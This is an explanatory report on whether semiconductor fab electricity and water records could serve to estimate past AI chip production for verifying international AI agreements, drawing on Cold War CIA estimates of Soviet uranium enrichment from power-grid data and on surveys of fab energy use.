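# Fab electricity and water consumption as proxies for historical chip output

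## What fab utility records might reveal about past chip production

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes chips on silicon wafers. It runs day and night and uses a great deal of electricity and water, and the company, its utilities and sometimes its regulators keep records of how much. An outside party might use those records to estimate how many wafers the fab made in past years. The main reason to try is that most proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would limit AI by controlling the specialised chips it runs on. The parties to such an agreement would need to know how many of those chips exist when it begins, including those that left the factory before anyone was counting.

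### The missing starting count

Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that millions of AI chips already exist and that they know of no central tracking of them. They expect new chips to be easier to track, since fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced ones and inspectors could follow each chip from there.

The starting count could resemble the one in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would give each country 120 days to find and register every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. The H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, serves as the unit of measurement. The register would list the type, quantity and location of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist. Broken chips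 would stay on it until somebody had certified their destruction.

A rival government then has to decide whether to believe the register. Scher and colleagues would check it mainly against chip makers' and distributors' sales records for the previous few years. That should work well when the seller is in a third country, but less well when the chip maker is in the country under suspicion, because one government could then influence both the register and the sales records. The draft's notes mention that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. Utility records could help here because other organisations keep them for other reasons, and many date from before anyone had a motive to falsify them. A determined state could still falsify them.

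In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. They think much of the remaining 4.5 million is probably traceable too, which would leave something like a million chips unaccounted for. They use this figure as a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The ceiling is sensitive to errors in the total, so if the true total were 5% higher, another million chips would be unaccounted for and the ceiling would double.

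A country's chip stock is what its own fabs made, plus imports, minus exports and scrapped chips, so even a perfect production figure would not be enough to determine it. Fab utility records can help estimate only domestic production, and they don't show where the chips went. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, none of which would have affected electricity or water use at Chinese fabs. AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, so an analyst needs only recent records.

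### How a fab makes chips

A wafer is a thin disc of very pure silicon, 300 mm across in modern fabs. The fab builds circuits on it one layer at a time. For each layer, machines lay down a film, coat it with a light-sensitive material, project a pattern onto it through a stencil called a mask, etch the pattern into the film, and rinse the wafer with ultrapure water. An advanced chip has dozens of these patterned layers, called mask layers, and a wafer can spend months repeating these steps. More mask layers mean more processing, and so more electricity and water per wafer. This use of electricity and water in processing is the physical reason to expect a link between a fab's metered consumption and its wafer output, which is the number of finished wafers it produces in a period (counted in 300 mm wafers unless stated otherwise).

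Manufacturers group their technology into generations, or process nodes, with names such as "5 nm". The number does not measure any length on the chip. In 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, most AI chips came from versions of the 5 nm node at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and probably only two or three plants supported that node. TSMC also uses some of the same processes to make smartphone chips.

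An AI accelerator is a chip, such as a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), designed to train or run large AI models. Most of the powerful ones use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the accelerator in the same package. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate HBM production. The memory and the accelerator normally come from different fabs, so making one finished product normally uses electricity and water at at least two fabs.

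### From the meter to the chip count

The inference runs from metered electricity or water to wafers, from wafers to the wafers that carried AI accelerators, and from those to working chips. For electricity it comes down to a short product:

chips = (E ÷ e) × a × d × y

Here E is the electricity the fab used over the period, and e is its electricity intensity, or total electricity divided by output, in kWh per wafer. The variable a is the share of wafers that carried AI accelerators, d is the number of dies (separate chips) that fit on a wafer, and y is the yield, the fraction of those dies that work. For water, litres replace kilowatt-hours.

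Only E is metered, so the analyst has to estimate every other quantity, and the errors multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst can estimate the number of wafers to within 20% either way and knows that between 10% and 30% of them carried accelerators. The highest estimate of accelerator wafers is then 4.5 times the lowest, with a factor of 1.5 coming from the wafer count and a factor of 3 from the accelerator share.

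A 300 mm wafer holds about 60 dies of 8 square centimetres, which is close to the largest size that standard equipment can print in one exposure. The last link, from AI wafers to accelerators, is still uncertain because some accelerators use two such dies and companies closely guard their yield figures. Most of what follows concerns the first two links, especially the one from meter to wafers, where there is the most to measure. The link from wafers to AI wafers is harder because electricity use doesn't show whether a fab made accelerators or phone chips.

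### Fabs in the verification proposals

The literature on verifying AI agreements covers both fabs and electricity extensively, but very little of it connects the two. The closest exception is a brief mention in an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), which works out how inspectors might verify a country's declared stock of AI chips, mostly with methods borrowed from nuclear inspections. A country could cheat by declaring its chip-making machines honestly but under-reporting their output. To counter this, Baker suggests putting instruments on the machines "(or power systems)" to monitor production, while also tracking the fab's material purchases and outgoing shipments. The instruments would be installed after an agreement existed, so they would not record past production. Baker presents the scheme to show that such verification is possible,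 not as a policy recommendation.

Utility records from known fabs don't reveal secret ones. The same study describes a similar problem with an earlier system of nuclear safeguards, which concentrated on the facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. To detect secret fabs, Baker proposes using satellites and other national intelligence, the sales of companies that supply fabs, and inspections of suspect sites.

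Scher and Thiergart propose sending inspectors into fabs to check, among other things, that the plants have the manufacturing capacity their owners claim, but their electricity methods are for data centres. One is to search the power grid for hidden sites, reasoning that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. Another, which they call power accounting, compares a data centre's actual draw with the draw expected from its declared chips. They warn that this gets difficult when a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and other kinds. One could run much the same test on a fab, comparing its actual draw with the draw expected from its declared wafer output. This would have a similar weakness, because a fab that makes several products on several nodes has no single expected figure for electricity use per wafer.

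The draft treaty's article on chip production would require monitoring of new AI chips from the fabrication of the logic chips and HBM through to packaging and assembly, and would halt production wherever monitoring proved infeasible. It leaves the monitoring methods to a future annex. Scher and colleagues, too, discuss power consumption with data centres in mind. They suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has secretly converted one into a data centre.

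Another argument against relying on electricity at all is that it has so many other uses. Partly for this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its scheme on accounting for computing hardware. The power meters it describes are in AI data centres. The objection is weaker at a fab's own grid connection, where the meter records only the fab's consumption, but it still applies because the fab may be making many things besides AI chips.

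Koopmanschap and Barten tabulated the measures in eight proposals. Three include fab inspections and six include some tracking of chip production. Five include power monitoring, but to find hidden computing facilities. Their own analysis of power monitoring mentions fabs only because a data centre drawing a steady 10 MW would blend in with them, as it would with smelters, paper mills and other customers whose load hardly varies over the day.

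No published study appears to have estimated a country's stock of AI chips from the electricity or water its fabs used, and existing proposals do not seem to offer a method. Anyone who wants such an estimate has to build it from measurements that engineers and companies made for other purposes. The older practice of estimating uranium enrichment from electricity use offers some guidance.

### Three uses of a consumption record

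How precise the estimate has to be depends on what it is for. Take a fab that used 100 GWh in a year, and suppose that a wafer there took somewhere between 1,000 and 2,000 kWh. (These are again round numbers chosen for the arithmetic.)

The most ambitious use of utility records is to estimate output without any production figure from the company. Here, that gives a range of 50,000 to 100,000 wafers. To narrow it, the analyst would need the fab's electricity intensity for the products it made that year. If that figure were too high or too low, the estimate would be wrong.

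Setting an upper limit on output is easier, because it needs only the lowest plausible electricity use per wafer. If that is 1,000 kWh, a fab that used 100 GWh cannot have made more than 100,000 wafers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests a similar limit based on a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines, which print the patterns. Those measures limit what a fab could make at full capacity. A utility record might lower the limit for a year in which the fab ran well below capacity, although an idle fab still uses a good deal of power. The limit fails if the record is incomplete, for instance because the fab also ran its own generators, or if the fab was more efficient than the analyst thought possible. For an agreement, an upper limit may well be enough, since a limit on what a country's fabs could have made also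 limits how many domestically made chips it could be hiding.

The remaining use of utility records is to test a declared output, the production history that a company or state reports to inspectors. If this fab's owner declares 40,000 wafers, that works out to 2,500 kWh per wafer, which is outside the expected range. The fab may have made more wafers than its owner admits, or it may have spent half the year starting up a new production line. The mismatch gives inspectors something specific to ask about.

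A declaration of 60,000 wafers would pass, at about 1,670 kWh each, even if the fab had really made 90,000. If the 30,000 missing wafers all carried large accelerator dies, at 60 per wafer, they would amount to 1.8 million dies before losses to defects. With a range this wide, the test can detect only very large understatements. It would work better if the owner had to report output by month, product and node, because inspectors could then predict each month's consumption separately, and a false declaration would have to match the records for every month.

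Economists have compared China's reported economic growth with its energy consumption and taken the mismatch as a sign that the growth figures were exaggerated. Wasil and colleagues cite this work as a precedent for finding unauthorised data centres, but it is closer to the fab case, where there is also an official figure to test. A country hiding chips would declare too few wafers rather than too many, so inspectors would look for more electricity use than the declared wafers could explain.

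## How electricity use was used to estimate uranium enrichment

In the early 1950s the United States wanted to know how many nuclear weapons the Soviet Union could build, but it had very little evidence of how much uranium the Soviets were enriching. The CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program to Mid-1957* (1954), which summarises an estimate agreed among the American intelligence agencies, lists this as one of the most serious gaps in their knowledge. To estimate the weapons stockpile, the agencies imagined several courses that Soviet enrichment might have taken and used an average. Five years later they knew the largest Soviet enrichment plant's electricity use to within about 10%, thanks in large part to a magazine photograph, but they found it harder to work out how much uranium the plant had enriched with that electricity.

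### Enrichment by gaseous diffusion

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that releases energy in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most reactors need fuel with 3–5% uranium-235, and weapons need about 90%. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their slight difference in mass.

The early industrial plants used gaseous diffusion. Operators turned the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and forced it through a porous membrane. Molecules containing uranium-235 are about 1% lighter and move slightly faster, so they are slightly more likely to get through. Even a perfect membrane would raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of only about 1.0043 per pass (the square root of 352/349, the ratio of the two molecules' masses). The gas therefore has to pass through a long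 chain of membranes, called a cascade. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, it takes some 1,400 stages to reach 3–4% uranium-235. Each stage has a compressor to push the gas and a heat exchanger to remove the heat of compression.

Engineers measure a plant's output in separative work units (SWU), because a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes far more work than a kilogram of reactor fuel. The work also depends on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves behind in its depleted stream, known as the tails. The formula is:

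SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x ÷ (1 − x)]

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. Producing a kilogram of 5% uranium takes 7.9 SWU if the tails contain 0.25% uranium-235. If they contain 0.20%, it takes 8.9 SWU but about a kilogram less natural uranium.

Most of a diffusion plant's electricity drives its compressors. If operators push twice as much gas through twice as many identical machines, they use about twice the electricity and get about twice the separative work. The electricity used per separative work unit (SWU) therefore depends mainly on how good the membranes and compressors are, and much less on the plant's size or whether it is making reactor fuel or weapons material. The World Nuclear Association puts it at 2,400 to 2,500 kWh per SWU.

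Gaseous diffusion uses a lot of electricity. Electricity accounted for 70% of production costs at Paducah in Kentucky, the last American diffusion plant, and by one estimate enrichment took 7% of all US electricity at the height of the Cold War. A plant on this scale needs heavy power lines and gives off enough heat to show up in thermal images.

### The photograph of the dispatching board

In *The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt, then a CIA analyst, describes how the agency estimated the power going to Soviet atomic sites in the Urals. In August 1958 his colleague Charles Reeves, a power engineer, showed him a picture in the July issue of the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk* of the Sverdlovsk office where dispatchers controlled the Urals electricity grid. Reeves had once controlled Boston's power supply from a similar room.

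The board on the wall looked like a diagram of the region's main power stations, transmission lines and substations. Three atomic sites drew power from that grid: a plutonium complex at Kyshtym, a gaseous diffusion plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, and a closed site near Nizhnyaya Tura whose purpose the CIA did not know. If Reeves could read the board, he might work out how much power each site received.

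The Soviet authorities treated Urals power data as secret, and somebody had taped over the names and meters on the board. The picture also left out the board's edges. Reeves didn't know how large an area the board covered, which voltages it included, or what the symbols meant. If the dots on a substation's panel stood for transformers, he could estimate the power flowing through a large substation fairly directly, but if they stood for switches, he would have to calculate it from the number of lines and the output of the power stations at the other end.

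Reeves first recognised one panel as the Kama hydroelectric station, because its transmission lines were connected in the same way as in a diagram he had seen in a Soviet trade journal. The Soviets had also published that two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, so he could follow those lines across the board to the substation's panel, and go on from there to others. Sometimes he could check his reading. For example, a British delegation that visited two power stations in 1957 reported five turbogenerators at one and eight at the other, and the panels Reeves had matched to them seemed to show the same numbers.

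He needed another three months to be sure of the details and two more to work out what they implied. By his own count he used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 4 reports by visiting delegations, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. Cameras on drifting balloons had also photographed the paths cleared through the forest for power lines.

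One of the most useful sources was a Soviet book celebrating 40 years of electric power in the Urals. It gave the length of the first 220-kilovolt line from the Nizhnyaya Tura power station "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railway and found that it ended at Verkh Neyvinsk, short of Sverdlovsk. He then showed that two such lines ran to Verkh Neyvinsk and only one continued to Sverdlovsk.

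By April 1959 he had worked out that seven 110-kilovolt and three 220-kilovolt lines supplied the Verkh Neyvinsk complex. He estimated that the enrichment plant received 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%, about half of what the American plant at Oak Ridge used. For the plutonium reactor at Kyshtym, he estimated 150 MW, plus or minus 30%.

That July a U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh Neyvinsk. The substations were much as Reeves had deduced, and he had correctly identified the dots as switches. From the photographs, analysts concluded that his electricity figure for the plant was only about 10% too high, well within his stated margin. Their own figure was also an estimate, and they checked only the electricity, not the enrichment.

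### Subtracting everyone else's electricity

The CIA's economists also worked on this question, by trying to estimate how much electricity a region generated, subtracting what its ordinary industry and towns consumed, and attributing the remainder to the atomic sites. They measured electricity in kilowatt-hours over a period, rather than in megawatts flowing to a plant at a given moment as Reeves did, because most industries' demand rises and falls. According to Lowenhaupt, managers had considerable doubts that either method, or both together, would ever give reliable figures.

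Subtracting ordinary electricity use from total generation carries the errors in both figures into the remainder. As an invented example, suppose a region generates an average of 5,000 MW, its ordinary users take 4,000 MW, and an analyst knows each figure to within 5%. The remainder could be anywhere from 550 to 1,450 MW. If the analyst has also overlooked an aluminium smelter, the estimate will count the smelter's consumption as uranium enrichment.

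American analysts looked for such overlooked users. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961) puts the region's generating capacity at about 6,500 MW and describes a search for new industries that might explain so much capacity. The analysts found none in the area they searched, although cloud hid part of the ground. Further west, two probable 110-kilovolt lines ran into a cloud-covered area where the analysts knew of no industry that would need that much power. Attributing electricity use to a fab would be similarly difficult if the only record covered a whole industrial park.

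Reeves's estimate was limited in a different way because it described a single moment. He dated the photograph to between mid-1957 and July 1958. To estimate a stockpile, analysts also needed the plant's power use in every earlier year. Reeves and the economists spent another year compiling a history of the electricity supply to the Urals sites from 1947 to 1957.

Aerial photographs were not much help with dates. Lowenhaupt's *Mission to Birch Woods* describes a U-2 flight in August 1957 over another atomic site, near Tomsk in Siberia. The photographs showed a diffusion plant about one-sixth the size of Oak Ridge's, with four buildings in operation and a fifth under construction, but not how long any of the buildings had been running. Many of those dates came from a defector who had served there in a military construction brigade.

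### From megawatts to uranium

A plant that draws a steady 1,000 MW for a year uses 8.76 TWh. At 2,500 kWh per SWU, that is enough for about 3.5 million SWU. Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, gives figures that work out at about 211 SWU per kilogram of 90% uranium. The plant could therefore have made about 16.6 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for about 830 warheads at 20 kg each. With Reeves's margin of 15%, the range is about 14 to 19 tonnes.

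If the plant had been half as efficient, needing 5,000 kWh per SWU, it would have done only 1.75 million SWU, enough for 8.3 tonnes. The power lines, substations and load would all have been the same, so the analysts could not have determined which figure was right by studying the grid further.

The real plant may have been less efficient than that. Podvig, who reconstructed the history of Soviet enrichment largely from Russian books and articles published after the Cold War, estimates that the diffusion plants at Verkh Neyvinsk (now Novouralsk) had a combined capacity of only about 0.9 million SWU a year at the end of 1957. The calculation at 2,500 kWh per SWU gives nearly four times as much. At 0.9 million SWU a year, a load of 1,000 MW would mean the plants used almost 10,000 kWh per SWU.

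Some of the gap may have other causes. Reeves's figure was a little high, some of the power may have gone to other uses on the site, and Podvig inferred the capacity from scattered statements about machines and relative output. But the 2,500 kWh figure describes mature plants, and early Soviet machines were probably much less efficient. The machines also changed quickly. By Podvig's account, modernisation between 1958 and 1962 doubled the site's capacity to about 1.8 million SWU a year. An analyst who applied one value for electricity per SWU to the whole period would have misjudged some years, even if the value was right on average.

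According to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, US intelligence observed in 1965 that it had reasonably accurate estimates of the power going into the Soviet diffusion plants, but that its estimates of their efficiency, and therefore of what they could produce, were very uncertain. Improving them would have required detailed knowledge of Soviet diffusion technology and plant operations, which neither aerial photographs nor grid analysis could supply.

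It is hard to say how accurate the resulting stockpile estimates were. *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), an archive's summary of an American estimate from about 1961, puts Soviet production through the middle of that year at the equivalent of 76 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium. A rough interpolation between the capacities Podvig gives for the three plants then running yields about 13 million SWU, or a little over 60 tonnes. If so, the estimate was quite good, though it may have been partly luck. The accompanying forecast, a total of about 285 tonnes by mid-1966, was much too high. Reaching it would have taken almost 9 million SWU a year, far more than the combined capacity Podvig gives for those years.

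### The undetected move to centrifuges

While American analysts were trying to estimate the diffusion plants' efficiency, the Soviet Union began to replace diffusion with centrifuges. A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride in a tall cylinder at very high speed, so the heavier molecules collect towards the wall and the lighter ones nearer the centre. One centrifuge handles little gas but separates the isotopes much better than a diffusion stage, so a cascade may need only 10 to 20 stages. According to the World Nuclear Association, centrifuge plants use about 40 to 50 kWh per SWU, roughly one-fiftieth as much as diffusion.

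According to Bukharin, the Soviets started a pilot centrifuge plant at Novouralsk in 1957. The first part of a much larger plant was running there by 1962, and the whole plant by 1964. In a July 1964 National Intelligence Estimate, US analysts judged that significant Soviet production by centrifuge was unlikely, based on the size of the diffusion complex. They seem to have reasoned that a country that had built so much diffusion capacity was probably not relying on any other method, so their careful measurements of electricity use helped to mislead them.

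Podvig dates the large plant at Novouralsk somewhat later, to 1964–66, but he also says centrifuges started up at another site, Zelenogorsk, in June 1964. By either account, the Soviets were already using centrifuges on an industrial scale when the Americans judged it unlikely.

The new centrifuge plant would have been almost impossible to detect from its power use. Podvig estimates its capacity at about 0.72 million SWU a year, which raised the site's total capacity by some 40%. A diffusion plant of that size would draw about 205 MW at 2,500 kWh per SWU, but centrifuges would have drawn only about 4 MW at the modern figure of 50 kWh per SWU. Early Soviet centrifuges may have needed more electricity, but even at ten times the modern figure they would have added only about 40 MW, and Reeves knew the site's load only to within 150 MW.

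The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had considered centrifuges but gave up on them because they kept breaking down. Scientists in several countries later found that centrifuges could enrich uranium cheaply and efficiently, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*. One American study, in declassified documents from the National Security Archive (2022), found that a small centrifuge plant for making weapons material would need only about 3 MW. It could fit in a modest building and would be hard to detect, especially in an industrial country.

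The Soviet government also tried to keep its use of centrifuges secret. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet centrifuge project, patented a design in the West after he was allowed to leave. According to a Soviet centrifuge designer's memoirs, quoted by Bukharin, officials in Moscow regarded the patent as plagiarism but decided not to object, so that foreigners would keep thinking the Soviet Union relied on diffusion. This seems to have worked, since *Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), a summary of a top-secret American document from September 1969, still describes Soviet centrifuge work as experimental and speculative.

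The error would have grown with time. Podvig attributes about 70% of all Soviet separative work up to 1988 to centrifuges. At 50 kWh per SWU for centrifuges and 2,500 for diffusion, that 70% would have used less than 5% of the electricity. An analyst who knew only the total electricity use and assumed it all went to diffusion would have missed most of the output.

### Reactor fuel or weapons

Even an exact figure for separative work would not have given the size of the weapons stockpile, because the same plants can make reactor fuel. By the World Nuclear Association's figures, a tonne of natural uranium can become 120 to 130 kg of fuel for power reactors or 5.6 kg of weapons-grade material. A typical large reactor needs about 140,000 SWU a year. The 3.5 million SWU in the earlier calculation could supply 25 such reactors for a year, make 16.6 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, or do some of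 each, and the plant would use much the same amount of electricity in each case.

This mattered less in the 1950s than it did later, because the Soviet Union then had few reactors that ran on enriched uranium. Podvig estimates that Soviet plants had done about 400 million SWU of work by the end of 1987. He assigns 107 million of this to fuel for power reactors, including 40 million for customers in Western Europe, 28.5 million to fuel for submarines and other ships, and half a million to research reactors. That leaves 264 million for weapons-grade uranium, so an analyst who assumed that all the work went into weapons would have overestimated the stock by about half. An analyst who estimates AI accelerator output from a fab's electricity use faces the same kind of problem, because only a share of the fab's wafers carry accelerators.

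From the 264 million SWU, Podvig estimates that the Soviet Union produced 1,250 tonnes of uranium enriched to 90%, plus or minus 120 tonnes (about 10%). Most of that error comes from uncertainty about the amount of separative work, and a smaller part from not knowing how much uranium-235 the plants left in their tails. As a check, he cites a 1993 remark by Russia's atomic energy minister that the 500 tonnes then for sale were around 40% of the country's reserves. This also implies a total of about 1,250 tonnes, although Podvig warns that the minister may not have been counting quite the same things.

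Podvig's range is much narrower than Cold War analysts could have justified. He derived it from accounts of which machines each plant used, when each building opened, and when the operators replaced or upgraded equipment, not from electricity use. Most of the remaining uncertainty about separative work comes from the dates of those upgrades.

### The conditions that made it work

Reeves could estimate the power going to Verkh Neyvinsk because the plant was so large. It drew about as much power as a city, through lines built mainly to supply it, and offices, lighting and workshops would have used only a small part of that. A centrifuge plant would have drawn too little power to distinguish from the site's other uses.

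Diffusion plants ran at a steady load, so if a plant draws 1,000 MW on an ordinary day, an analyst can multiply by the hours in a year to get a fair estimate of its annual consumption. The same calculation would fail for a factory that runs one shift or shuts down when orders fall. The analyst also needs the date of every expansion to avoid counting years of production from machines that had not yet been built.

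The next step, estimating output from electricity use, worked as well as it did because nearly all the electricity went into one process, and because the SWU measures that process whatever the final product is. The Americans also knew how much electricity their own diffusion plants used per SWU. This gave them a starting point, though not a reliable one, because the Soviets had designed their plants independently.

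A fab resembles a diffusion plant in its size and round-the-clock operation. But chip output has no equivalent of the SWU, since a wafer counts as one wafer whether it has a few simple layers or dozens of complex ones. A new generation of chips sold openly is harder to conceal than a centrifuge, because anyone can buy a chip and examine it, but this would not help with chips a state made in secret for its own use.

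To estimate either uranium enrichment or chip output from electricity use, an analyst has to know what equipment was running in each year. The CIA knew how much power went into the Soviet plants and had a reasonable idea of how diffusion worked, but it could not see inside the buildings. Inspectors with access to a fab could see its present machines, and for earlier years they could ask for purchase orders, installation dates and maintenance logs to compare with the electricity records.

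## Which parts of a fab's electricity use follow its output

A fab uses much of its electricity to keep the air clean, the building cool and the machines ready. These jobs take nearly as much power when few wafers are passing through as when the fab is full. The larger the share of electricity that goes to them rather than to processing, the less closely the fab's consumption follows its output. A uranium diffusion plant, by contrast, used less power when it did less enriching.

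### Where the electricity goes

Process tools, the machines that work on the wafers, usually use more electricity than anything else in a fab. In the late 1990s SEMATECH, a research consortium of chip makers, and EPRI, an American electricity research institute, collected data from 14 fabs in Asia, Europe and the United States. According to EPRI's *Worldwide Fab Energy Survey Report* (1999), tools used more than 40% of the electricity, chillers about 25%, and the units that recirculate clean-room air about 11%. Everything else, including fresh air, exhaust, nitrogen, compressed air and ultrapure water, used a little under a quarter. The fabs volunteered and mostly measured their own use, but Hu and Chuah (2003), in *Power consumption of semiconductor fabs in Taiwan*, got a similar result for nine Taiwanese fabs: 40.4% for tools and 56.6% for all facility systems combined.

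The tools' share has probably grown since then. In *Fab Energy Analysis* (2011), Pillai pooled three surveys by SEMATECH's manufacturing arm, ISMI, and calculated that between 1997 and 2011 the tools' energy use per unit of production halved, while all other energy use per unit fell to a quarter. If the tools' share was 40% in 1997, it would have been about 57% by 2011. This fits the 2011 survey, which put the share at more than 50%, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Semiconductor Plants Show Dramatic Energy Reduction, Says Report*.

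All these surveys predate the use of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography in mass production. EUV machines print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and each current one draws up to 1,170 kW. The analyst firm TechInsights estimates that they account for about 11% of a fab's electricity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyst firm raises alarm about EUV chipmaking tools*. The firm projects the same share for 2030, when EUV machines would use 6,100 of the 54,000 GWh consumed annually by 59 fabs with EUV. The 11% is an average, so the share could be well above that in a fab that uses EUV for many layers.

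Newer breakdowns of the whole fab are cruder and come mainly from equipment suppliers. Applied Materials' *Leading chipmakers aim to make new fabs more sustainable* describes a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month and uses roughly 1 TWh a year, about half of it in processing equipment. Applied Materials staff gave a different split in Semiconductor Engineering's *Saving Energy In The Fab*: 44% for the tools, 40% for equipment that serves them directly, such as vacuum pumps and gas treatment, and 17% for building infrastructure. In Edwards' *Fab mitigates carbon footprint with new energy efficiency initiatives*, pumps and gas treatment use 20% of one fab's power. These figures differ partly because some analysts count a tool's pumps as part of the tool and others don't.

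### Wafers, weather and constant loads

The fans that recirculate clean-room air run at a nearly constant rate because the air has to stay clean whether or not wafers are in the room. The cooling load for this air is also much the same all year. For one fab with a year of hourly data, EPRI's figures imply that a change of about 55°F (31°C) in outdoor temperature would change this load by 10%.

The energy needed to condition fresh air depends much more on the weather. A fab constantly blows out contaminated air and replaces it with outside air, which it cools or heats and brings to the right humidity. EPRI compared typical US fab locations, and its fitted line implies that a site with an average temperature of 69°F (21°C) needs six or seven times as much cooling per unit of fresh air as a site at 45°F (7°C).

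The chillers supply cold water for both kinds of air and for the tools, so their electricity use depends on the weather and on the heat the tools give off. Nearly all the electricity a tool uses becomes heat, so a tool idling at high power also adds to the chillers' load. The fabs' engineers had trouble dividing this load among the systems. The shares they reported typically added up to only 62% of the chillers' output, and the survey team gave up its plan to correct the results for weather.

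The electricity used for ultrapure water and compressed air only partly follows output. Pumps keep the purified water circulating even when no tool is drawing any, but the plant has to purify more when the fab rinses more wafers. Compressed air works the valves in the tools, so demand rises with activity, but air leaks even when the tools are idle. The electricity used by vacuum pumps and gas treatment usually depends on the number of tools switched on, which can stay the same for months while output falls.

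Total load also varies. One American fab in the EPRI survey averaged 13.7 MW against a peak of 14.6 MW, but a fab in Asia averaged half of its 28 MW peak. An analyst who knows only a fab's peak demand or the size of its grid connection therefore can't assume that the fab runs near that level all year.

### Why idle tools keep drawing power

Operators rarely switch off a tool that has no wafers, because the next batch may be minutes away and a change in temperature or pressure inside the chamber could spoil it. They keep the heaters and pumps running, a state that engineers at the German chip maker Infineon call "warm steel". A tool that is shut down completely can take up to a week to return to its earlier conditions, according to *Simulation for an Energy-Efficient Semiconductor Manufacturing Network* (Ehm, Ismail and colleagues, 2024).

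ISMI found that heating and vacuum pumps account for 70–90% of a tool's power (*Strategies for energy reduction in semiconductor manufacturing*, Semiconductor Digest, 2008). In tests from 2000, some tools drew about as much power when idle as when processing wafers. In his 2008 MIT master's thesis on an Analog Devices fab, Branham likewise found that most of the supporting equipment ran all the time.

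*Energy conservation mode signalling standardization* (Crispieri and Czerniak, 2015) points out that manufacturers have long offered pumps that can slow down and gas-treatment units that can burn less fuel when there is nothing to treat. The difficulty was coordinating them with the tools. SEMI, the industry association that publishes technical standards for fabs, has tried to solve this with two standards, described in its *Being "Idle" to Make Money* (2018). Under E167, a fab's control system can signal to a tool how long it is likely to be idle, and under E175, the tool can pass a signal on to its pumps and gas treatment. A third document, S23, sets out how to measure and report a tool's energy use.

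The savings are small compared with the base load. ISMI's engineers found that idling a modern vacuum pump during unproductive periods cut its consumption by about 30%, Silicon Semiconductor reported. If pumps and gas treatment take 20% of a fab's electricity, as in the Edwards example, and half the tools are idle, a 30% saving on the idle tools' pumps and gas treatment would cut the fab's total by 3%.

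In *Discussion on Energy-Saving Design of Semiconductor Equipment Based on SEMI S23*, Ma drew on 150 field measurement reports in 2025 and found that many tools had no sleep mode, only a standby mode that used a lot of energy. As fabs adopt better idle modes, their electricity use should follow output more closely, so measurements from an old fab may not apply to a new one.

### Base load and marginal electricity

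The simplest model of all this has two parts:

E = E₀ + mW

E is again the fab's electricity use, and W is the number of wafers it processes in the same period. E₀ is the base load, the electricity the fab uses even when it processes no wafers, and m is the marginal electricity, the extra it uses for one more wafer. The electricity intensity, e = E/W = E₀/W + m, rises when output falls, even if the fab makes the same product in the same way.

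Infineon's staff used to assume that about 70% of a fab's electricity use was fixed and 30% varied with output. *Energy-Efficient Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hopf, Ismail and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a simulation that treated infrastructure as a constant load and gave each process a constant part and a part that rose linearly with use. Ehm and colleagues then modelled two products in more detail. Infrastructure used 66% of the electricity and equipment 34%, but much of the equipment's share was idle power, so about 90% of the total was fixed and 10% varied. On these figures, less than a third of the equipment's electricity use varied with output.

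This estimate relies partly on assumptions. Infineon had electricity records for whole buildings, so the researchers adjusted the simulation until it matched those totals, then checked it against measurements from some groups of tools and expert judgement. They treated the infrastructure's electricity use as entirely fixed, although some of it must vary with heat from the tools. Infineon specialises in power and automotive chips. In a fab for advanced processors, where tools probably use a larger share of the electricity, the base load could well be lower than 90%.

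The fab in Applied Materials' example uses 1 TWh a year to process 600,000 wafers. If 70% of that is base load, E₀ is 700 GWh and m is 500 kWh per wafer. If 90% is base load, E₀ is 900 GWh and m is about 167 kWh per wafer. When output halves to 300,000 wafers, consumption falls to 850 GWh in the first case and 950 GWh in the second. An analyst who still used the full-output average of about 1,670 kWh per wafer would conclude that the fab had made at least 510,000 wafers.

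Both m and E₀ vary. In the Infineon simulation, one product needed 32.5 kWh of variable electricity per wafer and the other needed 45.7 kWh, about 40% more. The products were simplified versions of real chips, so the ratio is more useful than the amounts. The base load changes with the seasons, so comparing the same months in different years is safer. Because a wafer can take up to six months to make, electricity use in March reflects the wafers in process that month, many of which the fab won't finish until summer.

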